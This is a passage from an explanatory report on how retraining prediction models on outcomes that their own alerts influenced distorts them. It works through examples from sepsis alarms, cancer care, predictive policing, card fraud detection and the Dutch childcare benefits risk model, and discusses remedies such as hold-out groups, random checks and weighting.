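The general defences limit how much any one source can change the model. Operators can cap the weight of each customer or each day's data, and use statistics that a few extreme values barely affect. In the outbreak example, two months at 30 cases raised the twelve-month mean from 10 to 13.3, but the median would have changed by about one case at most. These limits protect well against sudden, large distortions but poorly against slow ones, which resemble ordinary drift. To catch slow distortions, operators need to test each new version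 on a fixed set of cases that have carefully checked labels and are never used for retraining.

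## When alerts change the outcomes the system learns from

Staff who act on an alert unintentionally change the data that the system learns from. Even if the example hospital records every outcome correctly, it can't record what would have happened without the alert.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) explains how this affects a system that retrains. The first version of a score learns from patients whom nobody had scored, so it estimates the chance of the outcome given a patient's readings. The next version learns from patients whose doctors had seen the first score, so it estimates the chance of the outcome given the same readings and the use of the first score. That estimate is accurate as long as the first score stays in use, but the hospital then replaces it with the second. Liley and colleagues call this naive updating.

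They give the example of a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions, and a drug that makes an admission more likely. The first version rates patients on the drug as high risk, and doctors take them off it, so fewer of them are admitted. The training data for the next version still list these patients as having been prescribed the drug, which makes it look safer than it is. Suppose 20% of patients on the drug would have an emergency admission, against 10% of similar patients who don't take it, and doctors withdraw it from eight patients in ten. The admission rate among those originally on the drug falls to 12%. The next version then estimates the drug's extra risk at 2 percentage points instead of 10, and doctors who rely on it have little reason to stop prescribing the drug.

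Naive updating can also make a better model look worse. Liley and colleagues simulated a crude model that assigned each patient one of only two risks, and its estimates were off by 0.124 on average. A logistic regression was off by 0.056 when nobody acted on any score. But when the regression was trained on outcomes that staff had already changed by acting on the crude model's scores, its average error was 0.197, even measured against the altered risks it was supposed to predict. A hospital comparing that error with the crude model's 0.124 would keep the crude model.

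### Scores that settle and scores that swing

Consider a group of patients with identical readings, whose risk of sepsis is 0.40 under ordinary care. The higher their score, the more staff do for them, and the next month's risk is

risk = 0.40 × (1 − 1.5 × score).

The hospital retrains every month on the latest month alone, with enough patients to measure the risk exactly.

| Month | Score in use | Risk after staff respond |
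|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Eventually | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each new score is on the opposite side of 0.25 from the last one, and 60% as far away. The scores settle at 0.25 because that score prompts just enough treatment to bring the risk down to 0.25. The score then accurately predicts the risk after the treatment it prompts, but a doctor who took it for the risk without extra treatment would underestimate that risk by 15 percentage points.

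Now suppose that staff do nothing extra for scores up to 0.30 but act fully on higher scores, which cuts the risk to 0.05. The first score is 0.40, so staff act and the risk falls to 0.05. After retraining, the score is 0.05, so nobody acts and the risk returns to 0.40. The scores alternate between 0.40 and 0.05 for as long as the hospital keeps retraining, and every other month these patients miss a treatment that works.

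Liley and colleagues proved that under repeated naive updating, scores must eventually either settle or swing between two values. When staff respond to a score *s*, the resulting risk is *h*(*s*), and each refit replaces *s* with *h*(*s*). A higher score brings more treatment and a lower risk, so *h* slopes downwards and *h*(*s*) = *s* at only one score. Applying *h* twice gives a function that slopes upwards, so every second score moves in one direction only. Because scores stay between 0 and 1, those for odd months must level off, as must those for even months, either at the same value or at two different ones. If the slope of *h* where *h*(*s*) = *s* is −1 or steeper, the scores can't settle unless they start exactly there. In the first example the slope is −0.6. The proof assumes that *h* is smooth, so it doesn't strictly cover the threshold example, but the cause of the swing is the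 same.

The theorem also assumes that the mix of patients and the staff's response stay the same, that data are unlimited, and that each version learns only from patients treated under the version before it. The example hospital violates the last assumption because it pools twelve months of stays, and Liley and colleagues list the effect of pooling as an open problem. In the smooth example, pooling doesn't change where the score settles. In the threshold example, it slows the score's swings but doesn't stop them. If we ignore the coding delay, the score starts at 0.40 and staff treat the group for four months, until the average risk in the window falls to 0.28 and the alerts stop. The alerts resume nine months later, once the first treated month drops out of the window. This cycle repeats every thirteen months and could easily be mistaken for a seasonal pattern.

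None of this happens if nobody acts on the score. Liley and colleagues give the example of surgeons who use the heart-surgery score EuroSCORE II only to tell patients their chances, not to recommend for or against an operation.

### Stable models and optimal models

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt set out a general theory of such cases under the name performative prediction, meaning a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. The predicted outcome can become less likely or more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example of each. A navigation system sends so many drivers down the fastest route that it becomes congested, so the prediction is self-defeating, like a successful sepsis alert. A bank that charges higher interest to borrowers with a high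 predicted risk of default makes them more likely to default.

A self-fulfilling score moves steadily in one direction instead of swinging. Suppose a borrower's risk of default is 0.10 plus half the bank's score. Successive scores are 0.10, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.19, and they settle at 0.20. The default rate in the bank's records then matches the score exactly, although half of that risk comes from the interest rate the bank charged because of the score.

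The theory distinguishes stable models from optimal ones. Here, *θ* stands for a model's parameters, *D*(*θ*) for the data that result once people respond to that model, and Loss(*θ*, *D*) for the model's average error on data *D*.

- A model *θ*ₛ is performatively stable if no other *θ* has a lower Loss(*θ*, *D*(*θ*ₛ)). It is the best fit to the data that it helped to produce, so retraining gives the same model back.
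- A model *θ*ₒ is performatively optimal if no other *θ* has a lower Loss(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)). Here every candidate faces the data that it would itself produce.

In the smooth sepsis example, the stable score is 0.25, while the optimal score, the one that minimizes squared error, is about 0.32. The optimal score overstates the risk, which falls to 0.21 once staff respond. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.177 against 0.188 for the stable score, because rarer outcomes are easier to predict. A system tuned to minimize this error therefore gains by changing outcomes. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, not to health. By the formula, a score of 0.67 would prompt enough treatment to eliminate sepsis in this group, but its squared error would be 0.44.

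Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate the 2020 condition for retraining to converge. With *L* in place of one of their letters, it is

*εL*/*γ* < 1.

*ε* is how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. *L* is how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and *γ* is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply the error rises away from the best fit. For a single score with squared error, *L* and *γ* are equal, so the condition is *ε* < 1. The smooth example has an *ε* of 0.6 and converges.

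A threshold breaks this condition. If moving a score from 0.300 to 0.301 changes the risk from 0.40 to 0.05, no finite *ε* describes the response. This matters in practice because warning systems raise alerts at a threshold, and staff often do nothing below it.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by choosing at random among several versions of the model. They prove that for a wide class of learning methods, such a mixture is stable however people respond. But a stable mixture can still be bad for patients. In the threshold example, if the hospital trained each new version on all past months, the score would hover around 0.30, and staff would treat the group in about two months out of seven. The average risk would also be 0.30, so the scores would be right on average, but treating the group every month would cut the risk to 0.05.

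Economists have argued over this since at least 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern held that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved in 1954 that forecasts which account for their own effect exist. Perdomo adds an efficient way to find them, but also shows that they can be as poor as any forecast could be. If an event always happens exactly as often as the forecast predicts, a forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but no better than a coin toss, while a forecast of 0% would be right every time.

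### Hardt's stable signal

The convergence results of 2020 cover only weak feedback. In July 2026, Hardt, in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asked what happens when people's response to the model affects the outcome more than anything else does. He starts from an update with a simple form:

*f*ₜ₊₁ = (*αf** + *βf*ₜ) / (1 + *δ*).

- *f*ₜ is the model in use at round *t*, which gives each case a predicted value.
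- *f** is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. In Hardt's example of predicting how long people will watch a video, it could be the video's quality.
- *α* is the strength of that signal and must be above zero.
- *β* is the strength of the feedback. It is positive if predictions fulfil themselves and negative if they defeat themselves.
- *δ* is a penalty that the operator chooses. Training minimises the squared error plus *δ* times the square of the prediction, which pulls every prediction towards zero. Statisticians call this regularisation.

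The formula follows from the training rule. While *f*ₜ is in use, the average outcome is *αf** + *βf*ₜ. The value that minimises the squared error plus the penalty is that average divided by 1 + *δ*.

Each round multiplies the distance from the final value by *β*/(1 + *δ*), so retraining converges exactly when the size of *β* is less than 1 + *δ*. An operator can therefore make retraining converge, however strong the feedback, by raising the penalty. For example, two videos might have stable parts, *αf**, of 1 and 2 minutes of watching, on a platform where *β* is 3 because it promotes videos with high predictions. Without a penalty, the predictions for the first video run 1, 4, 13, 40 and keep growing. With *δ* at 6, they settle at 0.25 minutes for the first video and 0.5 for the second. Both numbers are far too low, but the better video still ranks higher. Hardt concludes that retraining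 preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not the absolute numbers.

Many warning systems also need the absolute risk. With *δ* at 1, the final score is always half the true risk, so an alert threshold of 0.20 would miss a patient whose true risk was 0.35.

The result also assumes that a prediction's effect (or, in an extension, its effect on the log-odds) is proportional to the prediction's size, and that there are enough data to measure average outcomes exactly. The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if *β* is the same for every case. When *β* varies, Hardt's formula gives each patient a final score of *αf**/(1 + *δ* − *β*), with that patient's own values of *αf** and *β*.

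In medicine *β* does vary, because some patients respond to treatment and others don't. One patient might have an untreated risk of 0.50 and respond well (*β* = −0.9), while another has a risk of 0.30 that nothing can change (*β* = 0). Without a penalty, the first patient's score settles at 0.50/1.9, or 0.26, and the second's stays at 0.30. The treatable patient now ranks below the untreatable one, so a hospital that has only one intensive care bed and gives it to the patient with the higher score would give it to the one it can't help.

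A penalty above 0.35 would restore the original order in this example. With *δ* at 1, the scores are 0.17 and 0.15. But the penalty restores the order by lowering scores so much that staff respond less, which raises the first patient's actual risk from 0.26 to 0.34.

Hardt's formula can also recover the untreated risk from three successive scores. In the smooth sepsis example these were 0.40, 0.16 and 0.304. Dividing the second change, +0.144, by the first, −0.24, gives the feedback strength of −0.6. The untreated risk is then 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.40. This method depends on the underlying risk staying constant, because drift between refits would distort the ratio. It also needs a lot of data. With 50 such patients a month, chance alone moves each measured risk by five to seven percentage points, which makes the ratio very unreliable.

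### Retraining in simulated intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues tested the problem in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, a 2022 preprint that led to a journal article in October 2023. They used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, and models that predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days. They simulated doctors acting on the predictions, varying how often doctors followed them and how well the treatment worked. To compare versions fairly, they set each model's threshold to catch 90% of cases.

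According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. The likely reason is that the new training data included patients who looked very ill but survived because of treatment. The retrained model then gave similar patients lower scores, so it needed a lower threshold to catch 90% of deaths, which produced more false alerts. At the example hospital, even the smallest of these losses, a relative drop of 9%, would lower specificity from 94% to about 86% and raise false alerts from 582 a year to about 1,400.

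A hospital can run into the same problem without retraining a model. In another scenario, the hospital first used a model to predict kidney injury, then built one to predict death. The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower because it learned from patients whose doctors had already acted on the kidney predictions. When the hospital introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, according to HCN Health's *Unraveling the Unpredictable*.

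The treatments were simulated, so the losses depend on how effective the researchers assumed them to be. Still, interaction between models seems hard to avoid in a hospital that uses many. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid calls this "a model-eat-model world" and recommends that hospitals keep track of which patients a prediction has affected. Few hospitals could separate the models' effects later without such a record.

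### Models that stay accurate while doing harm

Operators can at least notice a drop in accuracy, but *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes models that become more accurate as they harm patients.

In the paper's main example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients near the end of life and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because their predicted survival is better. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

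Some invented figures show the effect on the AUROC. Half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Before the model was introduced, everyone got radiotherapy, and tumour speed predicted survival with an AUROC of 0.60. Afterwards, patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get it, and the AUROC rises to 0.71 even though 20 more of every 100 of these patients die within six months.

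A falling AUROC does not prove harm either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that when a system's users treat the patients with high scores, the meaning of a change in AUROC depends on what happened before.

| Treatment before the model | AUROC after the model goes live | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Rises | Harmful |
| Nobody | Falls | Beneficial |
| Everybody | Rises | Beneficial |
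| Everybody | Falls | Harmful |

A sepsis alarm that prompts a new treatment belongs in the first two rows. If it works, high-risk patients do better, and their outcomes become harder to tell apart from those of other patients. An alarm that brought every patient it flagged down to the same risk as everyone else would have an AUROC of 0.5 for its alerts, and an operator who looked only at that number would switch it off. When alerts prompt treatment, operators therefore need to know how staff responded as well as how accurate the scores were.

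Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a score is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has made no difference to outcomes. The reasoning is short. The score matched each group's risk before and still matches it afterwards, so no group's risk has changed. Either staff treated the same patients as before, or the change in treatment had no effect. (Retraining can restore calibration in a useful system, but only by changing the score.)

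Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no indicator and an earlier policy of treating either everybody or nobody. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, so the table is a guide to what can happen rather than a test to apply. For a reliable answer, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to a random selection of care-givers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other care-givers' patients.

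### Withholding the score from some patients

A similar comparison can protect the training data. In each round, the hospital withholds the score for a random group of patients, called a hold-out group, and trains the next version only on them. Doctors still treat these patients by ordinary judgement, so their outcomes show the risk without the score's influence. Liley and colleagues point out that a random hold-out group also works as a trial of the score, because the hospital can compare the two groups' outcomes. (It helps only if somebody records the outcome for every case, which tax offices and fraud teams often don't do.)

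Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, studied how large such a group should be. A larger group makes the next version better but leaves more patients without a score. The paper gives conditions under which a best size exists and shows how to estimate it for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

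The trade-off is easy to see in a simplified form. Let *N* be the number of patients and *n* the number held out, and assume that a score trained on *n* patients loses a fraction *k*/*n* of the benefit of a perfect one. If the benefit of a perfect score to one patient counts as 1, the total loss is

*n* + (*N* − *n*) × *k*/*n*,

which is smallest when *n* = √(*kN*).

If *k* is 400, a score trained on only 400 stays, with about 12 cases of sepsis, is useless, and the example hospital should hold out 2,000 of its 10,000 stays a year. It would lose 36% of the possible benefit: 20 points because a fifth of patients get no score, and 16 because the score is imperfect for the rest. A hospital group with a million stays would hold out 20,000, or 2%, and lose only 4% of the benefit. The value of *k* is a guess, but whatever it is, a hospital with four times as many patients needs a hold-out group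 only twice as large. Hold-out groups therefore suit large systems much better than single hospitals. A small hospital might use a hold-out group only for recalibration, which needs fewer patients.

The ethical objection is serious, because about 60 of the example hospital's 2,000 held-out stays would involve sepsis, and the alarm would have caught 36 of them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines the practice under four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' choices, and justice. It also compares hold-out groups with randomised trials. Doctors usually justify a trial by saying that nobody yet knows which treatment is better, and the trial ends when the answer is clear. A hold-out group has to continue for as long as the system retrains, even after the hospital has good evidence that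 the score helps.

Many hospitals, however, have no such evidence. If nobody has tested a score in a trial, the patients without it may be better off, as they would have been at the cancer centre. Having no hold-out group can also harm patients. In the threshold example with a twelve-month window, naive updating left the whole group untreated for nine months out of every thirteen.

If the hospital holds out individual patients at random, it spreads the loss evenly, but a doctor who sees scores for some patients may start to treat the others differently too. Holding out a whole ward avoids this but puts the entire loss on that ward's patients, who may also differ from patients elsewhere. Asking patients for consent respects their choice, but those who agree may not be typical.

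### Recording or fixing the response

Liley and colleagues prefer a remedy that withholds nothing. It measures patients again after staff have acted and includes the treatment in the model. In the drug example, doctors would receive the scores in January, and the system would record prescriptions again in February. It would then learn from what patients were taking after doctors had seen the scores, so it would not underestimate the drug's danger.

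This works only if the records capture what staff did and why. A nurse's extra checks on a patient may not be recorded. Doctors also tend to treat the patients who look worst to them, for reasons the record may not show. Patients on antibiotics could then develop sepsis more often than untreated patients with the same readings, and a model trained on those records without adjustment would associate antibiotics with higher risk. Data from before the score was in use can help separate the effect of treatment from other factors, but analysts then have to work out how much of the difference between the older and newer data comes from drift.

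Another option is for the hospital to fix how doctors respond to the score, with a rule such as "if the score is above 50%, stop the drug." The hospital then leaves the scoring method unchanged and adjusts the rule at each round, looking for the one that prevents the most harm with the staff and money available. Because the analysts know exactly what the rule did to each patient, they can still estimate how risk depends on a patient's condition. But doctors lose discretion, and if they override the rule, the calculation fails. Liley and colleagues also warn that software that prescribes treatment this way may be regulated as a medical device.

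In a section that didn't go through peer review, they suggest keeping every old score and adding new ones. Staff respond to the first score, then to a second that estimates the risk remaining after that response, and so on. Each score keeps a clear meaning because the hospital maintains the conditions under which it was accurate. But staff would have to respond to more scores with every update, and the total cost of treatment could grow without limit. In some of the simulations, the scores moved chaotically instead of settling or alternating.

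## When alerts decide which outcomes are recorded

Hospital staff usually notice when a patient gets worse, even if no alarm sounds, but a tax office finds out that a claim is false only if an official checks it. If a model selects which claims officials check, its selections also determine which outcomes it is later retrained on.

Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for the cases somebody chose to check. In the sepsis examples, alerts changed what happened to patients, but here the model changes only which outcomes are recorded, and the number of false claims stays the same.

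*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the machine-learning work on this problem to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Medical researchers have written about it since at least 1983, under the name verification bias. Doctors tend to order the definitive test for patients who already look ill, so they can't easily tell how a cheaper test performs on everyone else. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have turned up to court. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the problem, including hiring, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

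### Two identical districts

Suppose a tax office covers two districts, and 5% of claims are false in each. For historical reasons, it checks 60 claims in the first district and 40 in the second, and finds three false claims in the first and two in the second. If it divides the next 100 checks in proportion to the false claims it found, the split is 60 to 40 again, and on average it stays there. Every round seems to confirm that the first district has more fraud. If the office instead sends all 100 checks to the district where it found more false claims, it finds five there and no longer collects any data on the other district.

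Real finds also vary by chance. If the office uses only the latest round's finds to divide the checks, a district with an unlucky round gets fewer checks and so probably has fewer finds next time. One district usually has all the checks within about ten rounds, and there is a 40% chance that it's the second district. The district left with no checks can't recover, because without checks it has no finds.

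The office could avoid most of this by dividing finds by checks. Three finds in 60 checks and two in 40 are both 5%. A model that learns from all the checked claims, including those that turned out to be correct, does something similar, so it is much safer than one that only counts finds. It can still go wrong if the office checks only where the estimated rate is highest. If the true rate is 5%, 40 checks have a 13% chance of finding nothing, and after one such round the office might never check the second district again.

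### The urn model of policing

Some predictive policing software counts the crimes that officers discover. PredPol, a system that Los Angeles and other US cities have used, forecast crime from past incidents in each area. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this kind of system as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for incidents recorded in area A and black balls for incidents recorded in area B. Each day the software draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends an officer to the area it stands for. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour. The chance of discovering one is *λ*ᴀ in area A and *λ*ʙ in area B.

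When the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a value that depends on early luck, and collecting data for longer doesn't correct it. The value follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With three red and two black at the start, area A's long-run share of patrols averages 60%, but it has a 31% chance of ending up below half.

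When the rates differ, one area takes everything. If *x* is the share of red balls, the expected share of red among newly added balls is

*xλ*ᴀ / (*xλ*ᴀ + (1 − *x*)*λ*ʙ).

The urn can settle only where this equals *x*, which happens only at 0 and 1 if the rates differ. If area B has the higher rate, the share of black among the new balls is always higher on average than in the urn, so black's share keeps rising. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the rates are 10% in area A and 11% in area B. Matching patrols to crime would give area B 52% of them, but in the limit it gets them all.

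Approaching that limit can take a very long time, though. With these rates, the ratio of black to red balls grows only as the eleventh root of the number of black balls. For area B's share to rise from 50% to 90%, its number of records would have to grow by a factor of about 31 billion. The loop becomes a practical problem when the rates are further apart, or when the software discards old records so that recent finds always make up much of its data. In a simulation with estimated rates from two areas of Oakland, California (3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day), Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed per round. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share converged on 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

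Reports from residents reduce the problem because they enter the record no matter where the officer is. If reports carry half the weight and reflect the true rates, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland area 60% of patrols. Ensign and colleagues stress that this is still wrong, but an error of three percentage points is small for a police department. The assumption that reports reflect the true rates is a bigger worry, because people report some crimes much more readily than others, and people in some neighbourhoods report more.

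The proposed correction discards incidents in proportion to how often officers visit an area. If they visit one area 90% of the time, the software discards 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. Applied to the two tax districts, the correction keeps 40% of the first district's three finds and 60% of the second's two, or 1.2 from each. The software doesn't need to filter incidents that residents report.

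Ensign and colleagues also applied the filter to the data going into PredPol's published algorithm, without changing the algorithm. In 300 simulated runs of a year each, the unfiltered predictions varied wildly and didn't settle at the right split. The filtered predictions fluctuated around that split, though still with a lot of noise. The correction has to begin before one area has all the patrols, because after that there are no finds from the other area to keep.

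### Drug arrests in Oakland

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which compared police records with estimated drug use. Lum and Isaac combined a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics with answers to a national health survey, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city. Yet two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as the areas outside them.

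Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. Black people would have been about twice as likely as white people to live in the places where it sent extra patrols, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. In a second simulation, they assumed that officers would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra incidents back into the algorithm. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted places and the rest of the city kept growing.

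The 20% was an assumption, and no police force in Oakland was using the software this way. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol responded that it doesn't predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a reasonable defence of the product, since victims report most car thefts themselves, but in making it PredPol also accepts that the loop is a danger where police find the crimes. Another objection was that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

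According to The Markup (2021), a later study by PredPol's founders in Los Angeles found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts had chosen the hot spots. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it doesn't show that either was right, because analysts who work from the same records could easily have the same bias.

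### A hundred phone calls a day

Unlike drug crime, card fraud has victims who complain, so the system gets some labels without investigators checking. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied more than 75 million online transactions by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Each day a model ranks new transactions by risk, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards. In the main tests they could check 100 cards a day. If nobody checks a transaction and the customer doesn't dispute it within a set period (a week in most of the tests), the system records it as genuine.

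The model therefore has two sets of labels. The checked labels are recent but few, and they all come from cards that an earlier version flagged as suspicious. The delayed labels cover every transaction but are at least a week old. If engineers pool the two sets, the checked labels have little effect because the delayed ones far outnumber them.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on 15 days of checked labels and another on eight days of delayed labels, then averaged their scores. Each model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On both of their datasets, the averaged scores produced a larger share of correct alerts than a single forest trained on the pooled labels. The researchers also tried giving one model more weight, but a plain average was close to the best.

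The model trained only on checked cards also chose the top 100 better than the pooled one did. But it was by far the worst at ranking all transactions, presumably because it had seen so few ordinary ones. The company can accept that if it only looks at the top of the list, so AUROC would have been a misleading way to choose between these models.

Separating the labels also helped with drift. The researchers built ten artificial streams, each joining two months that weren't consecutive. At the join, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% in relative terms for the combined model, and by 12.5% for a model that used only delayed labels. This comparison favors the combined model, because the other model had no labels from the latest week.

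None of this removes the selection. If a new kind of fraud gets a low score from both models, nobody phones the cardholder, and the fraud is recorded only if the cardholder notices it. Benefit fraud lacks even that check, because no customer is reading a statement.

### The Dutch benefits model

Toeslagen, the benefits department of the Dutch tax office, began using a risk model for childcare and rent benefits in April 2013. A ministerial letter to the lower house of parliament in July 2020 described a self-learning algorithm with dozens of indicators. The junior finance minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, gave a much fuller account in November 2021 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

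Every month the model scored each new or changed claim from 0 to 1 for its estimated risk of containing a mistake. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had staff for, without knowing the scores or why the model had picked those claims. During the check, the family waited for its payment or increase, sometimes for months if the claim was new. The department stopped running the model in November 2019, when it moved staff to a backlog of objections and complaints. It formally abandoned the model in July 2020 because the model didn't comply with data protection law.

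The first training examples came mostly from claims that officials had already chosen to check by hand. Later, the results of checks that the model itself had prompted went back in as new examples, both the correct claims and the incorrect ones. So did some claims that the department had selected at random, though van Huffelen gave no figure for how many. Each refresh changed the weights, and indicators that had stopped predicting errors dropped out. (An "incorrect" label wasn't always reliable, since officials sometimes wrongly corrected a benefit because they had failed to record a parent's documents properly.)

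The childcare model's inputs included household income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home and the childcare provider. Families with an income below €20,000, single parents and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare claims. Van Huffelen attributed part of this to the benefit rules, which pay the most to people with low incomes, but wrote that she couldn't rule out bias in the model.

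Nationality was an explicit indicator, and not being Dutch raised the score. The department had included it partly because of a recent fraud involving Bulgarians and partly because staff said they found more mistakes in non-Dutch applicants' claims. According to van Huffelen, the indicator's influence shrank over the years as the model received more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality. The department dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

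If that account is right, retraining reduced this particular bias, the opposite of what happens in the urn, possibly because the Dutch model learned from correct claims as well as incorrect ones, and from at least some random checks. Van Huffelen also suggested that better help for applicants, including in other languages, may have reduced their mistakes. But nationality may also have influenced the model indirectly. A later letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), by then Aukje de Vries, disclosed that the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which the documentation described as a way to tell how long somebody had been in the country.

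De Vries also reported on the roughly 79,000 people officials had checked because of the model from 2014 to 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were again over-represented. The department had also passed scores to teams investigating suspected abuse, contrary to what the government had told parliament four months earlier.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had already concluded in July 2020, in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, that using nationality as an indicator in the model was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory.

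Amnesty International went further than these official findings in its October 2021 report, *Xenophobic Machines*, which attributed discrimination in the wider benefits scandal to the unregulated use of algorithms and called the affair a violation of human rights. The ministers' letters support part of this, but they don't establish how much of the harm came from the model and how much from harsh rules and officials' own decisions. Under strict application of the law, a family could lose its whole childcare benefit over a small mistake, no matter how officials had come to check its claim.

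The most specific claim about feedback comes from a University of Antwerp case summary. It argues that officials deliberately investigated foreigners, including all 6,047 parents of Ghanaian origin after suspicions about roughly a hundred, and that the model learned from these checks to treat foreigners as a risk. This is plausible for the early years, given where the first examples came from, but neither minister's letter confirms it. The summary also says that benefits stopped without any human assessment, whereas both letters describe officials reviewing the claims the model selected.

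### Random checks, weights and bounds

Suppose an office has 10,000 claims and the model gives 500 of them a high score. Officials check all 500 and find 150 errors. They don't check the other 9,500, so they don't know how many errors those contain.

The most direct repair is to check some of those at random. Suppose officials check 95 low-scoring claims, one in a hundred, and find two errors. Each of these stands for about a hundred claims, so the low-scoring group probably contains around 200 errors, more than the high-scoring group. The next version of the model can now learn what they look like, at least a little. (The same sample also helps to measure how many cases the system misses.)

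Random checks take staff time that could go to high-scoring claims. An office with no spare staff has to skip 95 of those claims to make room for the random checks, and could lose as many as 28 finds to gain two. The trade-off is worse for rarer events. When 0.2% of transactions are fraudulent, ten random checks a day find about one fraud every fifty days. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought that investigators would ignore requests to check transactions that were probably genuine. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) covers a possible compromise, active learning, in which the system chooses extra cases to check by how useful their results would be for training. This takes fewer checks, but the cases are no longer a random sample.

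Random checks also need weights. In the example, before weighting, 152 of 595 checked claims are wrong, or 26%. If each claim is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being checked, each low-scoring claim counts a hundred times and the estimated error rate falls to 3.5%, which is about right for all 10,000. Ensign and colleagues' filter uses the same idea, which survey statisticians have used since the 1950s. The weighted estimate is noisy, however. If officials had found one error or three in the random sample, the estimated total would have been 250 or 450 instead of 350.

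Weighting made alerts less precise when Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried it on the checked card transactions. Investigators were most likely to check the transactions most likely to be fraudulent, so the weights reduced the influence of those cases. As a control, the researchers selected transactions at random from those above €500, and weighting worked on that sample. Weights are therefore better suited to estimating rates across all cases than to picking the hundred most suspicious.

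They also depend on knowing each case's chance of being checked. That's easy when software selects the cases, but an experienced official might open a file because of something in a phone call that nobody wrote down. And if a kind of case has no chance of being checked, its weight would be one divided by zero. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even when the records contain everything that influenced the choice. They propose filling in some of the missing labels using cases on which experts consistently agree. This seems risky where the experts may share a prejudice, as the Dutch officials may have.

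Without any checks on a group, the data give only bounds. In the example without the random sample, the total number of errors is between 150 and 9,650. If the office assumes that low-scoring claims are wrong no more often than high-scoring ones, the upper limit drops to 3,000, which is still twenty times the lower one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives similar bounds for comparing algorithms with human decision-makers who see more than the records contain. To get exact estimates, it has to assume that selection depends only on recorded information and that every kind of case has a real chance of being checked.

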